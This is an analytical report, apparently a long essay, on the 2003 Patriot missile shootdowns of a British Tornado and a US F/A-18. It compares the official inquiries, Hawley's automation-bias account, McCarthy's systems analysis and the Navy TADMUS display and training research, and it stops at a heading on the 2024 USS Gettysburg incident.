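In Hawley's account, the loss of the Tornado made commanders want a second look before Patriot fired at anything. They left the system in automatic mode for ballistic missiles but had batteries put their launchers on standby, so that it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready status. On 2 April, the tactical director at the battalion command post responded to the track with the order "Bring your launchers to ready". He meant only to prepare, but because the system was in automatic mode, it engaged the track once a launcher was ready. The director either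 did not know this would happen or forgot it under pressure.

Under the new precaution, taking a launcher off standby prepared it to fire and, in automatic mode, also removed the last obstacle to firing.

This account differs from Central Command's in several respects.

| Question | Central Command's summary, as reported in 2004 | Hawley |
|---|---|---|
| What was the track? | White's jet, which operators mistook for an Iraqi missile | A false ballistic-missile track caused by electromagnetic interference |
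| What did the command post order? | The launch of two missiles, in The Washington Post's paraphrase; "launch status" for one battery, in the words NBC News quoted | Launchers to ready status, with no intention of firing yet |
| Why did the missiles hit the jet? | The crews were firing at the track they had mistaken for a missile | The interceptor's own seeker looked for a missile, found none and homed in on the jet |

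Hawley's version better explains how operators could mistake an aircraft for a much faster missile, which The Washington Post noted the summary did not explain. If interference produced the track, its speed need not have matched the jet's. The order to go to "launch status" is also closer to his account than to an outright order to fire. NBC News reported that, according to the summary, soldiers had violated the procedures for obtaining that status, but did not report how they had done so.

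Hawley's version has weaknesses too. He had studied the shootdowns for the Army, but he published this account nearly fourteen years later. It also requires the jet to have been close to the false track by chance, which he accepts, writing that the F/A-18 was "simply in the wrong place at the wrong time". Interference may instead have distorted the radar's reading of White's own jet, which would not require a coincidence. Riggs's account does not settle the matter, because he described both missiles that did not exist and friendly aircraft labelled as missiles.

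Hawley attributed the missile label to the system, while Central Command said the operators also mistook the track for a missile. In both accounts, people gave the label more authority by passing it on. The first battery reported the track, the command post designated it a missile, and the second battery's report appeared to confirm the designation.

A reply from White's transponder might have raised doubts, but neither The Washington Post nor NBC News reported whether anyone had queried it. A crew who believed they were tracking a ballistic missile would not have expected a reply. An operator could still have aborted the interceptors in flight. Navy officials told White's father that White had radioed that he saw two launches and tried to evade the missiles, which destroyed his aircraft in less than ten seconds. According to Hawley, an Army board later decided that the tactical director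 had enough evidence to stop the engagement after the launch. To do so, he would have had to doubt a track that two batteries and his own command post had just agreed on.

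## How was blame divided for the Patriot shootdowns?

The US military disciplined nobody for either shootdown. The investigators examined different questions, so a fact that cleared the crew in one report could count as a fault in another. The RAF Board looked for everything that had made the loss of the Tornado more likely. Central Command asked whether soldiers had been negligent or had broken their orders. Two later American reviews examined problems with Patriot and with the way the Army used it.

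### Eight factors and no single cause

According to the Ministry of Defence summary, the immediate cause of the accident was that a Patriot missile destroyed the aircraft. The Board named eight contributory factors without ranking them. Five concerned Patriot: the criteria for classifying anti-radiation missiles, the rules for engaging them, the firing doctrine and crew training, the battery's isolation from its headquarters, and the missing Mode 1 codes. The sixth was the Tornado's failed IFF. The last two concerned what planners had told pilots. The return procedures took no account of where the Patriot batteries were or how far their missiles reached, and the instructions for flying without a working IFF were misleading.

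The Board found that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the engagement, so the accident would not have happened without the IFF fault. It probably would not have happened with narrower criteria either, because the software would not have classified the Tornado as a missile if the criteria had excluded its descent. The Board claimed only that the missing data links had made a correct identification less likely.

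The Board did not blame the crew. It called them fully trained, while Flight International described them as newly trained. Both descriptions can be true, since the Board found that the training had neglected false alarms.

At an inquest in October 2006, the British coroner Andrew Walker called the navigator's death "entirely avoidable", according to BBC News' *RAF Iraq deaths were 'avoidable'* (2006). He returned narrative verdicts, which describe the circumstances of a death instead of putting it in a standard category. He had been willing to use a harsher category a month earlier, when he returned verdicts of unlawful killing on two British soldiers who died in the same war, according to a list published by the UK Parliament.

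### Rules followed and rules broken

Central Command cleared the crew that shot down the Tornado of negligence. According to the American Forces Press Service, its investigators decided that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", within the existing procedures and rules of engagement. The RAF Board agreed that the crew had complied with the rules, but it counted the rules as a contributory factor because they let a crew fire in self-defence on a friendly aircraft that the software had misclassified. If the crew obeyed bad rules, responsibility passes to whoever approved them. Central Command had run the war under those rules, so it had less reason than the RAF to pursue the question of who was responsible for them.

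In the F/A-18 case, Central Command found that soldiers had broken the rules for obtaining launch status, but it took no action against them. The Washington Post reported a spokeswoman as saying the investigators had decided "no disciplinary action was warranted". The findings took more than 20 months to appear because General John Abizaid, the head of Central Command, had asked for a review of them. The spokeswoman did not know what the review had concluded. White's father, who had been a combat pilot in Vietnam, said he did not hold the soldiers responsible.

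The Navy, which had lost the pilot, was more critical. The commander of its forces under Central Command set out his views in a letter of 22 August 2003. The letter became public through the White family's lawsuit, and the judge, Richard Stearns, summarised it in his ruling. According to Stearns (2008), in *Memorandum and Order on Defendant's Motion to Dismiss*, the letter criticised the tactical director at the battalion command post on several points:

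- He had apparently not "amplified" the data on his screen, meaning that he had not called up more detail to check whether the target was hostile, although the air commander's instructions required it.
- He and his colleagues had apparently not recognised that the target was taking evasive action.
- They had not ordered a hold fire, which would have made the interceptors destroy themselves in flight.

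The letter also contained a fact missing from press accounts of Central Command's summary. An AWACS, an aircraft that carries a large radar and helps direct the air battle, was correctly tracking White's jet as friendly. As with USS *Sides* in 1988, the correct identification did not reach the people about to fire. The Navy commander blamed this on an "institutional failure, through training and doctrine" to prepare Patriot for a battle that several services fought together. He also said White's transponder might not have been switched on.

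The letter is weaker evidence than a full investigation report. Stearns took these points from a brief by the manufacturer's lawyers, who chose them to show that the Army was at fault. The Navy also had an interest in blaming the Army.

### Known faults that nobody fixed

The Defense Science Board (2005), which gives the Secretary of Defense independent advice, was to draw lessons for Patriot and its planned replacement. Its task force judged Patriot's missile defence a "substantial success" because batteries had engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they defended. Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft in that war, apart from defending itself against anti-radiation missiles.

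The task force wrote that there was often too little data to establish exactly why the friendly-fire incidents happened, but it identified three shortfalls. First, the Mode IV identification system had "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises. Second, Patriot, the AWACS and the Navy's Aegis ships rarely shared and matched their tracks, so a battery could be "very much alone". Third, Patriot's operation was largely automatic, and crews had learned to trust the software. That suited a heavy missile attack, but coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while Patriot engaged nine missiles. The task force put the ratio of friendly to enemy objects at 4,000 to one, though these figures give a ratio closer to 4,600 to one.

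Some 60 Patriot units and 41,000 flights gave about 2.5 million possible encounters between a battery and a friendly aircraft. A fault that led to a shot once in a million encounters would therefore produce two or three shootdowns. Most flights came nowhere near most batteries, so the true number of encounters was smaller and the true error rate higher. But even a rare fault could cause a shootdown, which is why the task force wanted safe return corridors and more operator control as well as a repair to Mode IV.

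The task force was not surprised by Mode IV's poor performance but said it "remains puzzled" that the problem had never attracted enough support for a lasting fix. Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*, suggested that this was because officials had not considered identification equipment as important a purchase as large, expensive and highly visible programmes.

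The task force was formally independent of the Army but relied on it for much of its information. Its government adviser came from the Army office that bought air and missile defence systems, and he gave five of the seven briefings at its first meeting. The task force still criticised Patriot's displays, software and operating philosophy.

### An army that trusted its machine

After the war, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss, Texas, asked the Army Research Laboratory to help him understand how his branch had reached a state in which the shootdowns were almost inevitable, rather than to reconstruct them again. Hawley's team spent the summer and autumn of 2004 reading the reports of the boards of inquiry, interviewing people and watching Patriot crews train.

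*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) starts its explanation decades before the war, with Patriot's design. (MANPRINT was the Army's programme for fitting equipment to the people who use it.) The designers automated what they could and left the rest to the operators, without working out what the rest would be or whether people could do it. Operational tests then showed that the software sometimes misclassified tracks. Developers did not fully correct this, and the Army did not cover it in training. After Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi missiles in 1991, crews got into the habit of "trusting the system without question". They drilled fixed routines, and the air-defence branch tended to put inexperienced people in the battery control station and the battalion command post.

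Hawley concluded that these conditions had made operators prone to automation bias. He warned against blaming them too much, because they had largely done what the Army had taught them to do. In a passage he quotes, the Army's board of inquiry, whose report was classified, judged Patriot too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

When Vane asked for the study, he had already complained of operators' "lack of vigilance" and "absolute trust in automation", and the team named its work the Patriot Vigilance project. Although starting with a diagnosis makes a team more likely to confirm it, Hawley attributed most of the responsibility to designers, trainers and commanders rather than operators.

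Hawley also criticised his own profession. Human-factors specialists had assessed Patriot for some 20 years, looking mostly at controls and displays and relying on questionnaires. When tests revealed problems with human performance, the Army usually set them aside as training matters to fix later, and mostly never fixed them. The specialists knew the *Vincennes* case well, but Hawley found no mention of it in their documents on Patriot. He also explained that programme managers had to produce a plan to correct equipment faults found in tests, while evaluators could report training faults to the responsible command but could not require a reply. This difference may help to explain the task force's puzzle.

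Hawley gives the time for the Tornado decision as less than ten seconds, while the RAF Board gives about a minute. If Hawley is right, the crew had almost no time to check anything, and "automation bias" is a harsh name for accepting the only information available. With a minute, they could have made at least some checks. The two figures may cover different intervals, since ten seconds could be the time between the system's recommendation and the last moment to fire.

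### What the 18 per cent counts

The Army Research Laboratory's best-known figure is that 18 per cent of Patriot engagements in the war were fratricides, since two of the eleven US engagements were against friendly aircraft. Hawley's later article, *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), repeats this count, so it does not independently confirm the figure.

An engagement here is a decision to attack one target, however many interceptors the battery fires, so the two missiles that hit the F/A-18 count once. The total excludes tracks that crews considered but did not shoot at, including the false missile tracks they ignored. It also excludes the incident in which an F-16 fired on a Patriot radar, which the Defense Science Board counted as a third fratricide incident.

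With so few events, the percentage is unstable. One fewer shootdown would have made it 10 per cent, and one more would have made it 25. If each engagement is treated as an independent trial with the same chance of error, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for two errors in eleven runs from about 2 to 52 per cent. That assumption is doubtful, because the two shootdowns happened in different ways and the Army changed its procedures between them.

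The 18 per cent figure also depends on how many missiles the enemy fired. If Iraq had fired enough for 30 correct engagements, the same two mistakes would have come to 6 per cent, although pilots would have been no safer. The figure is the share of Patriot's engagements that were against friendly aircraft, whereas a pilot would want to know the risk per flight, which was two aircraft shot down in about 41,000 sorties, or roughly one in 20,000. Hawley reasonably called the 18 per cent unacceptable, since two fatal errors in eleven engagements is a poor record for any weapon, but it can't be used to predict how often Patriot would err in another war.

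### A failure of control at every level

McCarthy's MIT master's thesis, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (2013), applied a method devised by his supervisor, the engineer Nancy Leveson, to the Tornado case. The method treats an accident as a failure of control. Each level of an organisation has to enforce certain safety constraints on the level below, which requires a goal, the means to act, feedback about what is happening, and a "process model", or picture of the thing it controls. Accidents usually happen when that picture no longer matches reality. The analyst starts with the physical events and works upwards, asking at each level which constraint failed and why the people there acted as they did.

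McCarthy began with three hazards: a friendly aircraft flew within range of a battery, nobody identified it as friendly, and the battery engaged it. The first was unavoidable if the aircraft and the battery were both to carry out their missions, so he looked for the controls that should have prevented the other two.

| Level | Control that failed | Mistaken belief |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot battery | No Mode 1 codes, no data link, criteria too broad | The track was a missile, and Mode 4 would identify any friendly aircraft |
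| Tornado crew | No cockpit warning of the IFF fault | The IFF was working |
| Patriot battalion headquarters | Let the battery rely on Mode 4 alone | Possibly that Mode 4 would be enough |
| RAF air wing | No check of IFF replies in flight | The IFF was working, and pilots would hear of any fault |
| Land operations command | Did not tell batteries about friendly aircraft nearby | None given |
| Air operations command | Approach procedures ignored Patriot positions | None given |
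| Combined headquarters | Incomplete rules on IFF checks and shared airspace | A check on the ground was enough |

The right-hand column shows that at five of the seven levels, people relied on Mode 4 working and had no way of learning that it had failed. The RAF Board had listed the IFF fault and the battery's isolation as separate factors. McCarthy's analysis shows that the isolation made the IFF fault fatal, because it left Mode 4 as the battery's only source of identification. He also asked why nobody had reported the Tornado's missing replies at any point in its mission, a question the Board's summary does not answer.

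However, an analyst who looks for a failed control at every level is likely to find one, and the method does not rank the failures. McCarthy also worked from the published RAF and Defense Science Board summaries, so some of the beliefs in the table are his inferences. Leveson's approach deliberately avoids blame, on the grounds that it gets in the way of learning. That makes the approach useful for preventing future accidents, but it cannot settle whether anyone acted wrongly.

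### The manufacturer and the lawsuit

According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, Patriot's maker, Raytheon, has described it as having "automated operations" and a "man-in-the-loop (human) override". By this description, a person can always stop the system, so a wrong shot is partly that person's failure. Hawley went further, asking that soldiers make the final decision and not simply accept what the system recommends.

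After the Defense Science Board published its summary, a Raytheon spokesman told MIT Technology Review (*Preventing "Fratricide"*, 2005) that two of the main shortfalls went beyond Patriot. The task force had written this about identification and the shared air picture, but he left out its third shortfall, which concerned Patriot's own displays, software and way of operating.

Outside critics blamed the equipment more directly. Theodore Postol, an MIT professor who had challenged the claims for Patriot's success in 1991, told MIT Technology Review that batteries close together might have picked up one another's radar signals and created false targets, which the system then matched to real aircraft. He also thought the interceptors were at fault, since they had changed course sharply to reach the jets. John Pike, a defence analyst, thought the Army shared the blame because it had never planned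 to use so many batteries so close together. Ding (2024) argues that software decisions by senior procurement officials and contractors were central to both the *Vincennes* and the Patriot shootdowns, though he accepts that human error played a part.

White's widow, Akiko Ohata White, sued Raytheon in federal court in Boston in 2007 for herself and their three children. Her claims included negligence in design and manufacture. Fox News' *Widow of Navy Pilot Sues Raytheon Over Husband's Death During Iraq Invasion* quotes the complaint as alleging that misidentifications "occurred with alarming frequency" and that Raytheon knew about them. The family had earlier asked the company for a $20 million settlement, according to the Arizona Daily Star.

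Raytheon first argued that the case raised a political question that a court should not judge, the Army's decision to use Patriot in Iraq. Stearns rejected that argument in December 2007. Raytheon then argued that the Army had long known the limits of Patriot's target identification, had accepted them and had gone to war with the system. It added that the Army had concluded that its operators could have prevented the accident by following procedure. US law can protect a military contractor whose product met specifications the government approved, as long as the contractor disclosed any dangers that it knew of but the government did not.

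Evidence that people knew about Patriot's errors therefore helps both the family and Raytheon. Hawley's account of the earlier tests makes it more plausible that Raytheon knew about the errors, as the family alleged. But the Army ran those tests and read the results, which supports Raytheon's claim that the government also knew and accepted the risk.

The court never weighed these arguments. In September 2008 the Secretary of the Army, Pete Geren, asserted that information about Patriot's identification software and its rules of engagement was a state secret. Stearns read a classified statement in private and accepted the claim. He agreed that the family could make an initial case from public information, but found that Raytheon could not fairly defend itself without the secret material, and he dismissed the suit on 17 December 2008. According to his order, the Army had attributed the battery's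 performance partly to an "electromagnetic anomaly", which gives some support to Postol's theory that interference had created false targets.

### Did anyone call it anchoring?

The 1988 investigators explained the *Vincennes* crew's reports psychologically, as scenario fulfilment. The inquiries into the Patriot shootdowns mostly attributed the crews' belief to their training and their position in the organisation.

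| Who | Question | Explanation of the crew's belief |
|---|---|---|
| RAF Board, in the Ministry of Defence summary | What contributed to the accident? | Training to trust the system, with little on false alarms |
| Central Command on the F/A-18, in The Washington Post | What happened, and did anyone deserve punishment? | Matching reports that made operators "increasingly confident" |
| Defense Science Board | What should change in Patriot and its successor? | Training to trust the software |
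| Hawley | How did the air-defence branch get into this state? | Automation bias |
| McCarthy | Which controls failed at each level? | A wrong process model |

None of these explanations uses the word "anchoring" or "expectancy". Only Hawley names a psychological bias, automation bias. The RAF Board and the Defense Science Board come closest to this when they describe the crews' trust in the system, although both treated that trust as something the Army had taught. Expectancy may also have played a part, since both crews were on guard against missiles, but no inquiry tested whether that affected how they read their screens.

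Growing confidence would have been reasonable if the matching reports had come from independent sources, so Central Command's phrase "increasingly confident" does not necessarily describe bias.

The Navy letter comes closest to describing anchoring. A ballistic missile does not dodge, so the aircraft's evasive action was strong evidence that it had been misclassified. The tactical director had less than ten seconds to react. If he saw the evasive action and still believed he was shooting at a missile, he adjusted too little to new evidence. If he never looked, automation bias is the better explanation.

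## What was changed afterwards, and did it work?

After the 1988 shootdown, the Navy paid for research that tested a new display and new training on experienced officers in simulated air battles. After the 2003 shootdowns, the Army changed Patriot's firing rules during the war, and tested new software and a new command post about three years later. Both services also made changes that they apparently never tested in a published experiment, and the Army did not carry out some of the main training recommendations.

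### A display built around track history

The Office of Naval Research sponsored the Navy's programme, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996) traces the programme to two opposite mistakes. The captain of USS *Stark* judged an incoming aircraft harmless and lost members of his crew, while Rogers judged an airliner hostile. Making crews slower to fire would have protected airliners but put ships at greater risk, so the researchers tried to help officers understand each track better.

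The TADMUS researchers first watched experienced teams fight simulated battles on existing equipment. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996) reported in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* that teams confused track numbers, such as recalling 7003 as 7033, remembered climbing tracks as descending, and attached one track's history to another. Some teams kept their initial threat assessment for a whole scenario regardless of new information. Because experienced teams made these errors in a simulator, the false reports on the *Vincennes* in 1988 need no exceptional explanation, though the tests cannot show whether its officers mixed up track numbers or misremembered an altitude.

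The researchers also studied how officers size up a situation. In 87 per cent of the relevant exchanges of information, officers matched events to a pattern they already knew. In 12 per cent, they built an explanation for events that fitted no familiar pattern. The designers made panels for both approaches. The table is based on the description by Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison in *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*.

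| Panel | What it showed | Problem the designers had in mind |
|---|---|---|
| Track summary | The track's current speed, altitude, course and range, clearly labelled | Figures that are hard to find and read |
| Track history | A graph of the track's past altitude and range, with the reach of its weapons and the ship's | Having to remember earlier readings |
| Response manager | The earliest and latest useful moment for each planned action | Forgotten warnings and defensive measures |
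| Basis for assessment | Evidence for and against a threat, and the assumptions needed to believe in one | Settling early on one explanation |
| Comparison to normal values | Whether each reading fitted a typical threat or non-threat | Slow or partial matching |
| Priority list and alerts | The most urgent tracks and the next action for each | Fixing on one track and neglecting others |

The designers chose to show officers the reasons for an assessment and let them call up the raw data, because they wanted to avoid a screen that only told officers what to do. The display Patriot crews used in 2003 was closer to that kind of screen, showing a symbol and a recommendation to engage.

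Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly write that crews generally consider an aircraft above 20,000 feet no threat and one below 10,000 feet more of a threat, and find those in between hard to judge. Flight 655 spent its last minute between about 11,000 and 13,500 feet, so a single altitude reading could not have settled whether it was a threat. The history graph would have been much more informative, because it would have shown the airliner climbing steadily from the runway.

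The evidence panel might have helped in a different way, by letting someone notice that the spoken report of an F-14 didn't match the system's data. The *Vincennes*'s system never held a Mode II reply for the airliner, so a panel drawing on its data would have shown only the Mode III code. The panel would have helped a Patriot crew less, because the software's own classification was wrong. It would have helped them only if it had drawn on evidence the software had not used, such as the number of friendly aircraft returning to base.

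In 1988 Crowe asked for a mark on the large screen to show whether a contact was ascending or descending. Eight years later, Morrison and colleagues presented an altitude arrow as a unique feature of their prototype and wrote that officers using conventional systems had to infer the trend. The Navy had therefore not solved this problem on the equipment that Morrison's team used for comparison.

### What the display test measured

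The main test used eight expert teams and focused on each team's captain and tactical action officer. Each team worked through four crowded, ambiguous peacekeeping scenarios, two with its usual displays and two with the prototype added. The researchers varied the order so that practice would not favour either condition.

Teams with the prototype identified more of the important contacts early and midway through the scenarios, judged against a list drawn up by five independent experts. By the end both conditions were about equal, perhaps because the dangerous tracks had become obvious. Teams with the prototype were also more likely to take defensive action in time against imminent threats. Both advantages were statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

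Teams using the prototype also spoke less, and the rate at which they exchanged sensor data by voice fell significantly. Morrison and colleagues report a t statistic of 2.16 with 15 degrees of freedom. If that came from 16 paired comparisons, the fall was about 0.54 of a standard deviation, a medium-sized effect. But eight teams can supply 16 pairs only if each team counts twice, so the result would rest on fewer than 16 independent cases. About a fifth of all messages were requests or attempts to clear something up. With the prototype, fewer of these concerned speed, altitude, transponder replies or a track's identity. On the *Vincennes*, officers had got such facts from an overloaded voice circuit.

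These results are more relevant to the *Stark*'s mistake than to the *Vincennes*'s. Morrison and colleagues scored whether teams noticed important tracks and defended the ship in time, but did not report how many harmless aircraft teams fired on. They wrote that the evidence panel makes a crew less likely to engage a friendly or neutral track, and supported this with officers' high ratings of the panel for that purpose.

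The teams issued about as many warnings, and locked radars on to about as many tracks, with the prototype as without it. These counts don't show whether the display worked, because either a rise or a fall could have been taken as a success. Several of the experts argued that commanders with a better picture might rightly hold back from such provocative steps.

Researchers noted once a minute where the officers were looking, and in 66 per cent of these observations it was at the prototype. The officers mostly used the summary, history and response panels. They found the evidence panel most helpful when the data conflicted and they had time to study it. The *Vincennes* crew had conflicting data but no time in the last half-minute, so an officer would have had to open such a panel earlier, when the F-14 report first went round.

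The researchers tested all the panels together, so nobody knows which of them produced the gains. Afterwards they dropped the comparison panel, which officers had not liked, and linked the map to the other panels. They were still testing the revised version when they published.

### Training in doubt and in teamwork

TADMUS researchers also trained crews to examine their own judgements. *Critical Thinking Skills in Tactical Decision Making* (Cohen, Freeman and Thompson, 1998) describes a model of decision-making under time pressure, a training method based on it and experiments to test the method. Johnston and Paris reported that critical-thinking training, team-leader training and training under stress had all improved performance in experiments.

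Officers who learn to doubt their first judgement may hesitate when a real attack comes. *Training Critical Thinking Skills for Battlefield Situation Assessment*, by Cohen, Freeman and colleagues, describes an Army experiment in which training did not reduce officers' confidence in their evaluations or make them oversensitive to new information. This is some evidence against the concern, but these officers were assessing battlefield situations, not deciding within minutes whether to fire at an aircraft.

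The last TADMUS experiment combined training with the display. The programme's full training would have taken about twelve and a half hours, according to Johnston, Paris and Smith in *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*. The researchers planned a version lasting about five and a half. It started with two and a half hours of computer-based lessons on decision-making, built around incidents in a combat information center. Then came a half-hour teamwork workshop and two and a half hours of practice battles. After each battle the team reviewed its performance by replaying the scenario on the display and pausing at the hard decisions. The replay also taught the other watchstanders what the captain could already see and what they still had to tell him.

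*Application of Cognitive Load Theory to Developing a Measure of Team Decision* (Johnston, Fiore and colleagues, 2002) reports the results for 96 naval officers, with an average of nearly ten years' service, in sixteen teams of six. Eight teams received the training, and their captains and tactical action officers also had the display. The other eight had only the ordinary simulator and its familiarisation sessions. All sixteen then fought four 30-minute simulated battles in the Arabian Gulf, and a rater who did not know which teams had received the training scored their teamwork.

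| Teamwork behaviour | F statistic (1 and 14 degrees of freedom) | p-value | Approximate gap between groups, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information exchange | 15.77 | below 0.01 | 2.0 |
| Communication | 10.43 | below 0.01 | 1.6 |
| Leadership and initiative | 6.31 | below 0.03 | 1.3 |
| Supporting behaviour | 3.4 | below 0.09 | 0.9 |

The last column is calculated from the F statistics and the group sizes. The gaps are very large, and the largest is in information exchange, which was also weak on the *Vincennes* and the *Sides*, where correct suspicions that the aircraft was commercial went no further.

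There are several reasons to expect smaller gains at sea. The researchers could not assign officers to the two conditions at random, and with only eight teams in each group, the estimates are imprecise. The trained teams also had more instruction than the others, so the comparison can't show that this training works better than the same number of hours of ordinary practice. The rater was scoring the kinds of behaviour that the training had just taught. Because the trained teams also had the display, the experiment can't separate the effects of the two remedies.

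Johnston and colleagues also wanted to know whether teams performed better without working harder. They combined performance with the workload that each officer reported, after putting both on a common scale:

efficiency = (standardised team performance − standardised individual workload) ÷ √2

A positive score means that performance was high relative to effort. Captains and tactical action officers averaged 0.20 with the display and −0.32 without it. Their teammates hardly differed between the conditions, at −0.05 and 0.08. Because all six members of a team shared one performance score, the difference between roles must come from how hard the officers felt they were working. A lighter workload is still useful to a captain who is also fighting gunboats, but it does not necessarily lead to better decisions.

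The trained teams' advantage was also larger for late correct actions (0.14 against −0.18) than for on-time ones (0.01 against −0.05). Johnston and colleagues interpret this as careful deliberation. However, the difference between late and on-time actions was not statistically significant, and a late action may be too late in a seven-minute engagement.

None of this shows that the fleet adopted the display. In *Air Threat Assessment*, Liebhaber and Feher were still proposing guidelines for a threat-assessment display in 2000 or later.

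### Changes without a published experiment

Correcting the "unknown assumed enemy" rule, as Crist ordered, was much quicker than introducing a new display. The rule was a real fault, but the F-14 report on the *Vincennes* came from the Mode II reading, so a more neutral first label might not have prevented it. Later events do not establish whether the change worked either. US ships have not shot down another airliner since 1988, but such shootdowns were rare before the change too, and the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down a US Navy fighter in 2024.

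The reused track number got less attention. Fogarty had found no track crossover, which gave the Navy little reason to change how the data link assigned numbers. The TADMUS display helped somewhat, indirectly. Morrison and colleagues noticed that officers using it tended to refer to tracks more precisely, and that teammates asked more often which track an ambiguous order referred to, though the increase in questions was not statistically significant.

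Commanders changed Patriot's firing rules twice in under two weeks. After the Tornado shootdown, they had batteries keep their launchers on standby, a precaution that failed on 2 April. After the F/A-18 shootdown, according to Hawley's 2017 account, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, unless an Air Force controller specifically authorised it.

The new rule ended the self-defence exception under which a Patriot crew had fired on the Tornado. It also brought in people with access to other radars, who could have checked a missile symbol against them. But Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for a battery to ask permission, so the rule in effect stopped Patriot from being used. No Patriot fired again during the invasion, and luckily no more missiles arrived. The rule was therefore never really tested, either on whether it prevented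 mistaken shootdowns or on whether it would let missiles through. In 2017 the Air Force still held the authority to give permission.

The Army's 2003 lessons-learned briefing went further and recommended operating Patriot manually, Government Executive reported. It also called for direct communication between air-defence controllers and aircraft, and said that "every effort must be made to avoid autonomous fire units". In Patriot doctrine, an autonomous unit is one that has lost contact with its headquarters, as the battery that shot down the Tornado partly had, so this advice may have concerned radios as much as automation. Manual operation was practical against aircraft, but Hawley thought a salvo of ballistic missiles would overwhelm human operators.

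The evidence is thinnest for the Tornado's IFF. The fault suggests two repairs, a cockpit warning when the transponder loses power and a check of its replies in flight as well as on the ground. The RAF also needed to rewrite the instructions for flying without a working IFF, because the RAF Board had found them misleading.

US and allied forces have since moved from Mode IV to Mode 5, whose stronger encryption makes it harder for an enemy to send a false friendly reply. But no false reply misled the Patriot crews. The Tornado sent no reply at all, and a transponder without power cannot reply in Mode 5 either.

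### How the new Patriot performed in tests

The Army Research Laboratory's study of the shootdowns ended in October 2004 with recommendations that soldiers rather than software make the final decision to fire, and that crews gain much more expertise. According to Hawley's 2007 report, the Army then extended the project, first to work out in detail how to supervise an automated system and train crews well, and then to help put the results into practice.

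The main change was a new Fire Coordination Center at the battalion command post, modelled loosely on the combat information center of an Aegis cruiser. It was based on the view that two people in a van could no longer manage an engagement by themselves, and it was meant to move the decision to fire from the battery to this better-informed group. The Army also wrote a software package, Post-Deployment Build 6, to fix many of the problems that had appeared in Iraq. Outsiders cannot easily find out whether the package narrowed the criteria that the Tornado had met, because the Army protected information about Patriot's identification software as a state secret in the White family's lawsuit.

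Flight tests of the period could not show whether the changes worked, because hitting a target doesn't show whether a crew would hold fire against a friendly aircraft. The Pentagon test office's review for fiscal 2005, *PATRIOT/Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program*, covers five tests, in which Patriot hit its targets in three and missed in two. The office recommended more simulators that could load a battalion with realistic numbers of targets, including friendly aircraft, and tests during exercises with many types of aircraft.

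The operational test of the new software and command post examined how crews handled friendly aircraft. Hawley wrote that simulated fratricides, and conditions likely to cause them, were "still all-too-frequent". These conditions included lost tracks, wrongly matched tracks and failed network links.

The test does not prove that the new design was at fault. Hawley's team had watched the test unit prepare from autumn 2005 to summer 2006, and warned that its soldiers were finishing the training events without reaching the required standard. Better-trained crews might have done well, either because the design was sound or because their skill hid its faults. Hawley also had a stake in the result, because his team evaluated the human side of changes it had helped to promote. The Army's own evaluators supported him on one important point, concluding that the new software demanded more of operators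 than the Army's training standard provided.

According to Hawley, the request to release the software to units nevertheless reported that all was well and mostly ignored the problems with crews. He connected this to how the Army classified test results. It counted soldiers' performance under "supportability", meaning whether the Army could sustain the equipment in use, rather than under system performance. A battery's equipment could therefore pass even if its crew shot at friendly aircraft.

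### What had lasted by 2017

Hawley was moderately hopeful in 2007. He expected training to move from routine drills towards deliberate practice and active thinking, and described a trial of new methods as a tentative first step. Ten years later he reported that some of this had happened. The Army had accepted that Patriot's software is sometimes wrong, which he thought was perhaps the most important change. It had also increased oversight of decisions to fire. Trainees now worked through incidents like those of 2003 and learned how to query the system to confirm or reject a classification.

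The last change addresses automation bias directly, because it gives operators a reason and a method to check the data behind a symbol. It will help little if an operator has only ten seconds or does not know what a false track looks like.

Hawley found much less progress on time and skill. Courses were not substantially longer, and most of the new material had been added to existing ones. The Army had not adopted the new approaches to training that he and others had recommended. Its routine personnel practices still moved soldiers out of air-battle management posts before they became proficient. Incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in operational tests of software upgrades, particularly when events departed from the script.

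Hawley gives no figures for these incidents, so his account cannot show whether they had become rarer. It does show that they continued after the software repairs, and that crews still had trouble with situations they had not met in training. He blamed part of this on the timing of tests. The Army usually evaluated a system thoroughly only when development was nearly complete, when there was seldom time or money to redesign it. Crews, whose training was already too short, then had to compensate for any weakness that a late test revealed.

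## Did the same errors recur after 2003?

Air-defence crews have mistakenly shot down friendly or civilian aircraft several times since 2003. In the best-documented recent case, early on 22 December 2024, local time, the American cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired on two F/A-18F Super Hornets returning to the aircraft carrier USS *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. Her crew mistook the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles. The first missile destroyed one jet just after its two airmen ejected, and the second passed within about 100 feet of the other. The *Gettysburg* belongs to the same class as the *Vincennes* and also uses the Aegis combat system.

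The Navy released its investigation in December 2025. The report is 152 pages long (Marine Corps Times, 2025) and was the most heavily redacted of four on the carrier's deployment (Breaking Defense, *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG*, 2025). The official summary is one paragraph long (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations*, 2025). The details below therefore come mostly from passages that journalists quoted or paraphrased.

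### How two returning jets became missiles

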